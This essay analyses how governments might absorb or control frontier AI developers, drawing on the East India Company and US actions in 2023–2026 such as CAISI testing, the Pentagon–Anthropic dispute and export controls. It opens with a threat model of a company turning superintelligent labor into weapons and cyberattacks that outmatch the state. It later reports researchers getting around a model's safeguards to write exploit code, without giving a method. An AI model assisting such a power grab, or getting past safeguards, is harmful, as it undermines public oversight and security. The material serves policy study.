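The government's advantage in force would last only until the company could turn its lead in AI into weapons. Cotra thinks a company with sole access to superintelligent labor might quickly develop weapons that threaten even the American military. It would still need factories to produce most of them, which would take time and attract attention, but it would not need factories or soldiers for cyberattacks.

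Monitoring works only if officials can see the models a developer uses internally as well as those it plans to sell. Otherwise the government could overestimate how much time it has left.

The government must also decide that the moment has come. Forethought describes how a company might delay that decision for months or years. It could lobby, warn that interference would damage the economy, fight antitrust cases in court and try to make the government too reliant on its services. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington toward much stronger control:

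- a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold
- a major training run or advance that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

Late discovery and military dependence would also make it harder for the government to act.

All of this assumes that the government's leaders want to restrain the company, and leaders who gained from a developer's power might not.

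Forethought's reasons are fairly convincing for a developer whose lead builds up over years, but weaker for one whose lead builds up in months. Forethought also expects that if a private company reaches AGI first, its government will step in and hastily set up its own project without other countries. If that is right, the state would win, but not through gradual absorption.

### Is there a deadline?

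The fourth premise implies a deadline, meaning the last date on which a government could still overrule an unwilling developer. To meet it, a government has to start early enough to notice the problem and act on it:

latest start = deadline − time to notice − time to act

The time to act includes any pauses between the steps of a takeover. Suppose, only for illustration, that the deadline were the end of 2030 and that officials noticed the problem at once. A government that needed 145 months, as Britain did, would have had to start in November 2018, while one that needed only the 33 months of actual work could wait until March 2028.

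No one knows when it would become too late for states to absorb AI companies, and there may be no such deadline. If the leading developers stay close in capability, a government can turn to another supplier, and no single company escapes its control. If society adopts AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments may have decades before they depend on it. The deadline may also differ by activity, since a state could keep control of military supply long after it had lost track of what a developer does with its internal models.

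A government can also gain time for the remaining steps if it can stop a developer from training or using more powerful models. Parliament tried something like this in 1784, when it declared its opposition to further conquest in India, but the men it wanted to restrain were five months away and could ignore it. An American government can enforce an order much faster, but halting one developer lets others catch up, including foreign ones. Marcuzzi and Terzi say that states put off restraining their own companies because they fear falling behind.

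Gradual absorption could therefore still work if an early step gave the state a veto it could enforce and was willing to use. The later steps, such as learning to direct a developer's work or settling who owns the company, could then take years.

### Private ownership under lasting regulation

The conclusion that states will absorb AI developers quickly or not at all leaves out the possibility that a developer remains private indefinitely under rules that the state enforces. A developer that is never absorbed has not necessarily escaped the state. Drug companies, for example, can be privately owned, but they cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it.

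The Cairo Review predicts a similar process in the United States, where the government will first demand information, then require permission for some training and releases, and then bring the developers into defense work. It compares the result to the arms industry, with private owners, security clearances, compulsory reporting and priority for the government in a crisis. A direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. It therefore considers private ownership more likely unless a sudden leap in capability changes the politics. It argues that China has even less need to seize its developers because it can already steer them through licenses, data rules and the allocation of computing power.

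*Soft Nationalization*, a post on LessWrong, also expects government control to grow gradually. It calls a new Manhattan Project unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* agrees that formal nationalization is too clumsy, especially if AGI is close, but expects military and intelligence officials to exert control in other ways. If both are right, a short timetable makes full state ownership less likely, and governments will use whatever powers they can apply quickly.

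Current American proposals point the same way. *America Doesn’t Need a New East India Company*, from the free-market think tank CEI, criticizes plans by President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders for public stakes in AI companies, but notes that neither calls for outright nationalization. Developers may even welcome a small public stake. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* suggests that giving the state 1, 2 or 5 percent could give them political insurance.

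Some of these arrangements would in effect be absorption. A government that can direct a developer's computing power in a crisis has the final say over how it is used then, whoever owns the shares. Inspections and vetoes leave more decisions to the company, and could remain in place for decades without leading to further state control.

Lasting regulation would still have to be in place before the deadline, if there is one. A veto is of little use once a developer can hide its best models or the government relies on them too heavily to switch them off. The possibility of regulation therefore weakens the claim that states must absorb developers quickly, but not the claim that they must gain some enforceable power over them in time.

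The argument rules out repeating the British timetable if AI keeps improving at close to its present rate and one developer could pull well ahead of the rest. A government could still proceed in steps, but it could not wait nine years between them. It would also need to pass any new laws before the crisis it meant to use them in, because legislation is the part of the process that AI is least likely to speed up.

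## How far US control of AI developers has moved since 2023

The US government has shown that it can act within days or weeks. Between late February and mid-June 2026, it threatened to compel one AI developer to supply the military, shut that developer out of defense contracts, signed testing agreements with three others and set up a scheme for seeing new models before release. Ten days after that, it forced a model off the market. The longest gap between these measures was nine weeks. Whether they amount to a faster form of absorption depends on how much decision-making power each one moved to the state and whether the state kept it.

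### From a duty to report to voluntary testing

According to The Cairo Review, President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of powerful AI models to report their safety-test results and large computing clusters to the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defense. No single event forced the order, though it came 11 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commerce Department then began work on detailed reporting rules.

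This was the first stage in the strict sense, because developers were legally required to report. It lasted 15 months, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* describes the revocation as a sign of a lighter approach to regulation. Parliament, by contrast, built on the reporting duty it had created in 1773.

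The federal government continued to test AI models by agreement with their developers after the change of president. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can test what the underlying model can do. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models too.

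The government's legal position is weaker than it was in 2024, because a developer is free to stop sending it models at any time. But officials probably learn more than they did then, because testing a model reveals things that a company's own report might leave out.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The government's dispute with Anthropic began over the supply of its AI models to the military. American defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used its models.

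In fall 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an equivalent clause in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it, and on surveillance, arguing that existing law did not address what AI makes possible.

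On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply its models without the limits. The court later found it hard to see how one company could be both essential and a threat.

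Using the Act would have taken the state to the third stage, because it would have been ordering a company to supply a product against the company's judgment. Hegseth never used it. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using the company's technology. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply chain risk.

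The government punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its two limits, but the company kept them and lost a customer. The court found that the measures threatened to cripple Anthropic, yet investors still valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). The pressure fell short of control because Anthropic could still refuse in practice.

The January memorandum may matter more than the dispute. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. If those vendors have all accepted the clause, the state decides how its forces use their models, and it gained that power by choosing its suppliers. Developers can still decline to sell, and the clause gives the government no say over what they build or release to anyone else.

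### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts. Anthropic challenged one designation, made under a defense procurement statute, before Judge Rita Lin in California, who ruled for the company on March 26. The other designation rested on a law about the security of federal supply chains, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) challenged it directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 three appeals judges refused to suspend that designation while they considered the challenge, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported.

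Lin gave final judgment on August 27, mostly for Anthropic. She held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech, that Anthropic should have had a hearing first, and that the designation violated the statute. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three measures. The memorandum relied largely on the claim that Anthropic could access its models through a back door after the military had installed them. By August the government had dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticized it in the press. Lin also noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after banning it, and that the government was discussing work with the company's Mythos model.

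On September 25, however, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the supply chain law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* covered the May hearing, where Katsas worried that the model remained unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government."

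The courts applied different laws, so both rulings can stand. But they differ over whether a weakness that all frontier models share can justify excluding just one developer. If it can, a secretary could exclude any developer who turned down a contract term and cite unpredictability as the reason. On October 13, Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes its warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, likewise objects that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

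In practice, the designation is narrower than Hegseth first announced. During the litigation, government lawyers conceded that contractors could keep using Claude for anything outside their work for the department. They also conceded that a contractor could use it to write software for a military system, provided Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. The law-firm note *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists these concessions, which concerned the designation in the California case. A company under such a narrow designation would lose some contracts, but the loss would not force a large company to change its policy.

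The appeal was still open in November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take it, because in three major cases since 2018 that court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

During the British takeover, judges ordered the East India Company's directors to sign in the two later cases in which they resisted the Board of Control. An American developer, by contrast, can ask a judge whether the government has the power it claims, and at least one judge has found that it did not.

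### Access before release

The June 2 executive order came about two months after Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites no particular statute. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Officials had the same 60 days to design the voluntary framework for access to those models.

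The government can get access to a model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" do, and possibly well before the public does. Developers and officials choose those partners together, so if the framework works as intended, the state will have some influence over who gets a powerful model first. But the order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing.

The government had considered asking for more. A May draft would have given it 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump withdrew an earlier version over concerns that it could make American AI less competitive. Marcuzzi and Terzi found the same reluctance among the chartered companies' home states.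 The White House denied that it was overseeing models at all, calling such oversight "government overreach" in a post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

Lawyers doubt that developers will feel free to stay out of the scheme. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but points to the institutions it builds, including a government-managed review period. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* predicts that participation will be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from security officials.

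It is hard to check who is right because the government finished the framework in August and kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished. Three leading developers had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that even much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, and that smaller developers feared rules shaped by their largest competitors. Companies may be easier to supervise if they help write the rules, but the state then relies on them to identify what needs supervision.

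Some developers have asked for stronger rules than these. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. Pitt's act also gave the Board of Control a short deadline, but the directors still had to wait for the Board's approval. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, is closer to Pitt's act because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

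### The Fable 5 restriction

Two days after Anthropic published that proposal, the government blocked one of its releases under a different law. On June 9 the company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both.

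The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government offered little to counter it at the time. Its letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic wrote on June 12 that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The Cairo Review mentions the possibility of classified information about Chinese access to the model, but considers it unlikely to have been the main reason.

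The restriction took an odd form because it was an export control. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. Anthropic had to shut out its American users too, because it could not check nationality in real time. A developer that could might have kept serving them, and would have lost much less. The restriction was also compatible with the June 2 order, which stated that its own provisions did not authorize licensing but left the government's powers under other laws unchanged.

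The government eased the restriction in steps. It approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, at the cost of wrongly flagging more harmless requests. It also published a set of commitments:

- to give the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, with company staff working alongside the testers
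- to tell officials promptly about serious ways around its safeguards
- to show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them
- to set up teams for shared government priorities and provide computing power for government research

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, some of which continued earlier work. The government used a temporary ban to get cooperation that would outlast it. Parliament did something similar in 1773, when it made the East India Company open its accounts in return for a loan, but it wrote its terms into law, whereas Anthropic's commitments are promises. The government's main hold over Anthropic is that it could use export controls again, a possibility that Fortune noted was a concern for the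 company's planned stock market listing.

The government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This was a request, but it came around the time Anthropic was losing access to its customers.

### Which powers the state gained

The table places each measure on the four stages. "Before the first" means that officials see only what the company agrees to show them.

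| Measure | Legal basis | Trigger | Time to act | Stage | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report tests and computing clusters, October 2023 | Defense Production Act | No single event; ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 | 11 months | First | Revoked, January 2025 |
| CAISI testing agreements, extended May 2026 | Agreement with each company | No single event | – | Before the first | Five developers had signed by May 2026 |
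| Threat to compel supply without limits, February 2026 | Defense Production Act, not invoked | Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits | 3-day ultimatum | Third, attempted | Not carried out |
| Federal ban and designation under procurement law, February–March 2026 | Presidential directive and defense procurement law | The same refusal | 1 to 5 days after the public refusal | None; the state stopped buying | Ruled unlawful, August 27 |
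| Designation under the supply chain law, March 2026 | Federal supply chain law | The same refusal | 5 days after the public refusal | None; the state stopped buying | Upheld, September 25; request for rehearing pending in November |
| Pre-release access, June 2026 | Executive order citing no specific statute | Mythos, April 2026 | About 2 months | Before the first | Framework finished in August, unpublished on September 10 |
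| Ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Export controls | Report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | At most 3 days after release | Second | Lifted June 30 |
| Anthropic's commitments, June 2026 | Company promise | The ban | 18 days | Before the first | No enforcement mechanism |

The US government acted much faster than the British state, which took 11 to 22 months to respond to each of its crises, but the US measures were much less durable. The government withdrew the 2023 reporting duty and the export controls, and a court ruled against the widest part of the ban on Anthropic. Britain rarely reversed its steps, probably because each was an act of Parliament, which only another act could undo. None of the US measures came from a new act of Congress. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, an agency can lift its own restriction, and a judge can rule that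 an old statute does not grant the powers officials claim.

The Fable 5 restriction in June was the only measure that clearly overruled a developer's decision, and it used a power the government already had. But developers learned that the government would use export controls to stop a model already on sale, on little notice and without fully explaining why.

The measures also affected some of a developer's activities far more than others. The government tested models, stopped a release and argued over military use. But it has had no general right to information about training since it revoked the 2023 order, and none of these measures gave it power over the models that developers use internally to speed up research. If the government has only a limited time to establish control, training and internal use may well determine how long it has.

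### Is soft nationalization under way?

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that government control would grow gradually as officials combined measures in response to rising security concerns. It described 13 groups of measures, from closer monitoring to government-appointed executives. Several resemble what the government has done, including early access to models and limits on foreign customers, but a list this long was likely to include some of the government's actions, whatever they were. The prediction that control would keep growing is a better test, and the revocation of the reporting duty in January 2025 counts against it, at least for that period.

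The Cairo Review goes further, claiming that soft nationalization "is already underway." Its evidence comes partly from practice rather than law. It cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to advanced models and continuous consultation about major launches. The Pentagon wants models inside secure systems on its own terms, and Anthropic has placed engineers at the NSA. The article describes the result of the June order as state access without formal control, and argues that who decides on a release now matters more than who owns the company.

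The first of four objections to this case is that developers agreed voluntarily to much of what the government obtained. This is true of the testing agreements and the June framework, and the objection is strong for the period before June 12. After that date, a developer had to consider what might happen if it declined, so its choice was less free in practice than in law.

The measures were also improvised. The Cairo Review reports that officials, cloud companies and developers worked out the Fable 5 decision as they went along. Improvisation does not rule out absorption, since Parliament had no experience of governing India when it passed the Regulating Act. But Britain later made one office responsible for both examining and deciding. In the US, the Commerce Department does these separately. Its CAISI can examine models but cannot stop them. The department can stop them through export controls,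 but these come with no settled way of judging models. If Congress combined the two in a permanent process that covered every major release, the state would reach the second stage for releases and could stay there.

The two harshest measures targeted a single company. If Lin was right that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, the Pentagon dispute is weak evidence of a plan to control the industry. The agreements and the framework, however, either cover all the leading developers or are open to them.

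Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court and won part of its case, but it complied with the export controls on the day they were imposed. The government lifted those controls before any court had ruled, so developers' legal protection against them remains untested.

The evidence supports a limited version of the thesis. The government gained influence over releases during 2026, and it probably knows more about unreleased models than it did in 2023. It has not gained a lasting right to make the final decision on any of a developer's main activities, so absorption in the third-stage sense has not happened. The Cairo Review expected the Fable 5 dispute to strengthen the case for formal review powers, but the framework the government completed two months later was still voluntary.

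### China and the European Union

China had stronger powers over its AI developers before the US government began to build its own. Chinese developers have to file and register their models, and The Cairo Review describes the government also steering them through Communist Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, procurement and partnerships with state-owned companies. State-owned companies are investing in computing capacity, which the government can offer or withhold. On the four stages, China has firm powers to see and forbid, and it can direct a private company when it chooses, as it did with Ant Group.

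The Chinese government has a reason to avoid tighter control of its leading developers, which depend on skilled engineers, foreign contacts and the freedom to experiment. A company that spent its time reporting to officials could fall behind. The Cairo Review therefore argues that China is further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume. It also finds no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in military work, whereas the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies already use models from private companies. In military supply, at least, the American state may be more closely tied to its developers than the Chinese state is.

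American control also affects competition with China. Foreign customers who saw Fable 5 disappear overnight have a reason to prefer Chinese models they can download and run themselves. The Cairo Review warns that these models become more attractive each time Washington gains more influence over releases. Parliament never had to worry that restraining the East India Company would drive the Company's subjects to a rival supplier.

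The European Union has the clearest legal powers of the three. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce serious risks, and restrict the model or remove it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to every developer that sells in the EU and do not depend on a contract or the developer's consent.

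This puts the EU at the second stage for releases, with a limited power to direct how a developer makes its model safer. But its main sanction is to close its market. It cannot take over a California company's data centers or demand priority for its armed forces, and a developer willing to give up European customers could ignore much of what it demands. The American government can physically reach the leading developers and stop them within hours, but it has no permanent system for deciding when to do so.

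## Faster paths to state control

A president who wanted more than a temporary ban could compel a developer to supply the government, seize the company, acquire its shares, or set up a government project to build advanced AI. The first three can begin within days. Governments have tried each path in other industries, and those cases show how quickly control began and how long it lasted.

### Compulsion

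Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. One of its seven titles let the president requisition property. That power lapsed on June 30, 1953, according to Nicastro (2024), who testified for the Congressional Research Service. The government can therefore no longer take a company's property under the Act. The Act's powers over prices, wages, labor disputes and consumer credit ended the same year, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

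Three titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026):

- Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work.
- Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to increase production.
- Title VII contains definitions, a power to gather information and rules for voluntary agreements with industry.

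President Biden's 2023 reporting duty relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 probably relied on Title I, which Rozenshtein (2026) analyzes in detail in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Under a Title I priority order, a developer would have to serve the Pentagon before its other customers, but it would be selling the same product. Agencies routinely issue such orders. Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract it doesn't want if it is able to fulfill it, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions of his choosing. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, but they have hardly used it since, except to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

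Whether Title I could force a developer to alter its model depends on what the government asks for. The demand in February was probably for the existing model without the developer's conditions of use. Officials could argue that this would change only the terms of sale, because the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) would stay the same. The developer could answer that the conditions are part of the service and that it sells nobody an unrestricted model. The Commerce Department's rules help the developer, because they normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who refuses its regular terms. But the department can direct otherwise, and the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of that power arguably favors the government.

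An order to retrain the model would be much harder to defend, because a model without its trained-in limits looks like a new product. Some agencies believe they can demand products that a company does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, finds no clear support for this in the Act's text. The government could point to the Act's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology item. Courts might still apply the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize any executive power of great economic or political importance.

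The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order this. The FBI was relying on a vaguer statute than the Defense Production Act, so the government would start from a stronger position under the Act. A developer could also argue that choosing a model's values is speech, a question the Supreme Court has not settled. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* quotes an expert who calls both of the Pentagon's demands, for new terms and for a changed model, "without precedent under the history of the DPA."

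Compulsion could thus take the state to the third stage for military supply, but perhaps not for training. An order could take effect the day officials sign it. Ignoring it could be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. The threat of an order alone might make a company give in, although it failed with Anthropic.

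The power can also lapse, because Congress renews most of the Act for limited periods. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though a law firm's note, Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, considers it arguable that they can still place orders under some existing ones. The latest expiry date was September 30, 2026, but a temporary spending law keeps the Act in force for as long as that law lasts, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) gives the spending law's end date as December 11. A few provisions, including the one on voluntary agreements, have no expiry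 date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit is weaker than it seems, because a president can declare a national emergency himself. Presidents of both parties have also stretched the Act. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that it has become a general-purpose tool for subsidizing favored industries. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reports on a plan to spend the Act's funds on fuel production. But subsidizing companies is much milder than compelling them, so these uses do little to show that a president can dictate how a company trains its model.

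### Emergency takeover

The United States government ran the railroads for 26 months during and after the First World War. A 1916 army appropriations act let the president take over transportation systems in wartime. Congress declared war in April 1917, and by winter, loaded freight cars stood idle around the eastern ports because competing companies could not coordinate their traffic. President Wilson announced the takeover on December 26, and it began two days later.

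In March 1918, Congress agreed to pay each railroad company a rent equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and to return the lines within 21 months of ratifying a peace treaty. The government returned them on March 1, 1920, after losing more than $1 billion. The owners kept their shares throughout, so the state reached the third stage but not the fourth.

President Truman had no such law to rely on when he seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War. On April 4 the steelworkers' union announced a national strike for April 9. On April 8 Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills. The company presidents stayed on as managers for the government. The companies sued at once, and a district judge ruled for them on April 29. On June 2 the Supreme Court upheld that ruling by six votes to three, ending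 the seizure after 55 days. The workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Defense Production Act still contained its requisition power. The government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that using this power would have been too cumbersome for the emergency. Truman had acted faster by going around Congress, and the Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

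The majority held that a president needs authority from the Constitution or from Congress to seize private property, and that Truman had neither. In a separate opinion that has since had more influence, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes in 1947.

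A president who seized an AI developer without a new statute might be in the same position. Congress once granted a broad power to requisition property for defense, then let it lapse. A court could read the lapse as a refusal, although letting a temporary law expire is less explicit than voting down a proposal. Narrower powers survive. A provision of the 1948 military draft law lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for goods meant only for the armed forces. The Communications Act of 1934 lets him take control of wire facilities after he proclaims a state or threat of war. Congress wrote these laws for factories and telegraph lines, and a court would have to decide whether they cover a data center that stores model weights.

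#### The duty to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. This applies to temporary seizures too. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses at a coal mine it had seized and run during a wartime labor dispute. In a 1984 case brought by the chemical company Monsanto, the Court held that trade secrets can be property, so model weights would probably qualify.

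Under the Monsanto ruling, an owner also generally cannot stop a taking that Congress has authorized, and can only sue for money afterward. Without that authorization, a judge can order the government to give the property back, as happened with the steel mills. A statute therefore makes a seizure much harder to block, but it doesn't reduce what the government owes the owner.

The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion in total Defense Production Act funding for fiscal year 2027, around 3 percent of Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Only Congress could provide the rest of the money for a seizure. Justice William Douglas argued in the steel case that only the branch that has to pay for a seizure may authorize it.

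Some advocates of nationalization reject payment altogether. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the owners of AI companies should get nothing, unlike the owners of the companies France nationalized in the 1980s, who received large sums. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, but the Act has given the government no power to take property since 1953, and a new law that took companies without payment would violate the Fifth Amendment.

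#### Nexperia

In 2025 the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia without taking ownership, which avoided the cost of a seizure. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, has a Chinese owner, and makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. Officials feared that its chief executive was moving technology and production to China. On September 30 the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law on the availability of goods. His order let him block or reverse company decisions that threatened supply or know-how in Europe, while ordinary production continued. Within a week, at the request of Nexperia's own managers, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and placed almost all the shares under a custodian.

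On October 4 China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which finished most of the company's chips. Carmakers warned that they would have to stop production, and Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after 50 days. The court's measures stayed in force.

The minister had gained a second-stage power within a day of signing, and he gave it up under pressure from abroad rather than from a judge. If an AI developer depends on foreign chips, data centers or customers, its home government could face similar retaliation. For an American developer, the most plausible triggers for an emergency takeover are a serious accident, the theft of a dangerous model, or a refusal to supply the military during a war. A war would also allow the government to use the surviving seizure laws.

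### Shares and rescue

A government can take over a company fastest when the company is about to run out of money. AIG, then one of the world's largest insurers, had sold guarantees on mortgage securities and had to post cash if its own credit rating fell. Rating agencies downgraded it on September 15, 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve used its emergency lending power to offer AIG a loan of up to $85 billion in return for a 79.9 percent government stake. AIG's board accepted that evening, and a chief executive chosen by the Treasury secretary took over.

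The state reached the third and fourth stages in about a day, with the company's consent. Federal support peaked at $182 billion. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012, and the government made about $23 billion overall.

AIG's former chief executive sued through his investment company, Starr. In 2015 a judge found that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded no damages because shareholders would have been left with nothing if AIG had gone bankrupt. An appeals court threw out the finding in 2017 because the claim belonged to AIG, not Starr, so the legality of the exchange remains unsettled. In 2010 Congress barred the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to rescue a single company. A similar rescue of an AI developer would need money from elsewhere, and probably a new law.

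#### Stakes without a rescue

Intel was struggling in August 2025, but it was not close to collapse. On August 7, President Trump called for its chief executive to resign, and on August 22, Intel announced the government's stake, which CEI puts at $8.9 billion. The money came from federal funds already set aside for Intel, so Congress did not have to vote on the stake. CEI doubts that the stake will remain passive as promised, because managers want to please both shareholders and regulators, and the government is now both.

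The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the Trump administration held stakes in roughly 20 private companies by June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Some of the pressure to add AI developers came from the industry itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested a public stake to Trump in early 2025 (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). By July 2026 he was suggesting that the leading developers each give 5 percent of their equity to American public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times). Trump had spoken in June of a "partnership" through which Americans would share in the companies' success. Officials and executives had discussed having the companies hand over shares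 voluntarily, with the returns perhaps going to households as dividends.

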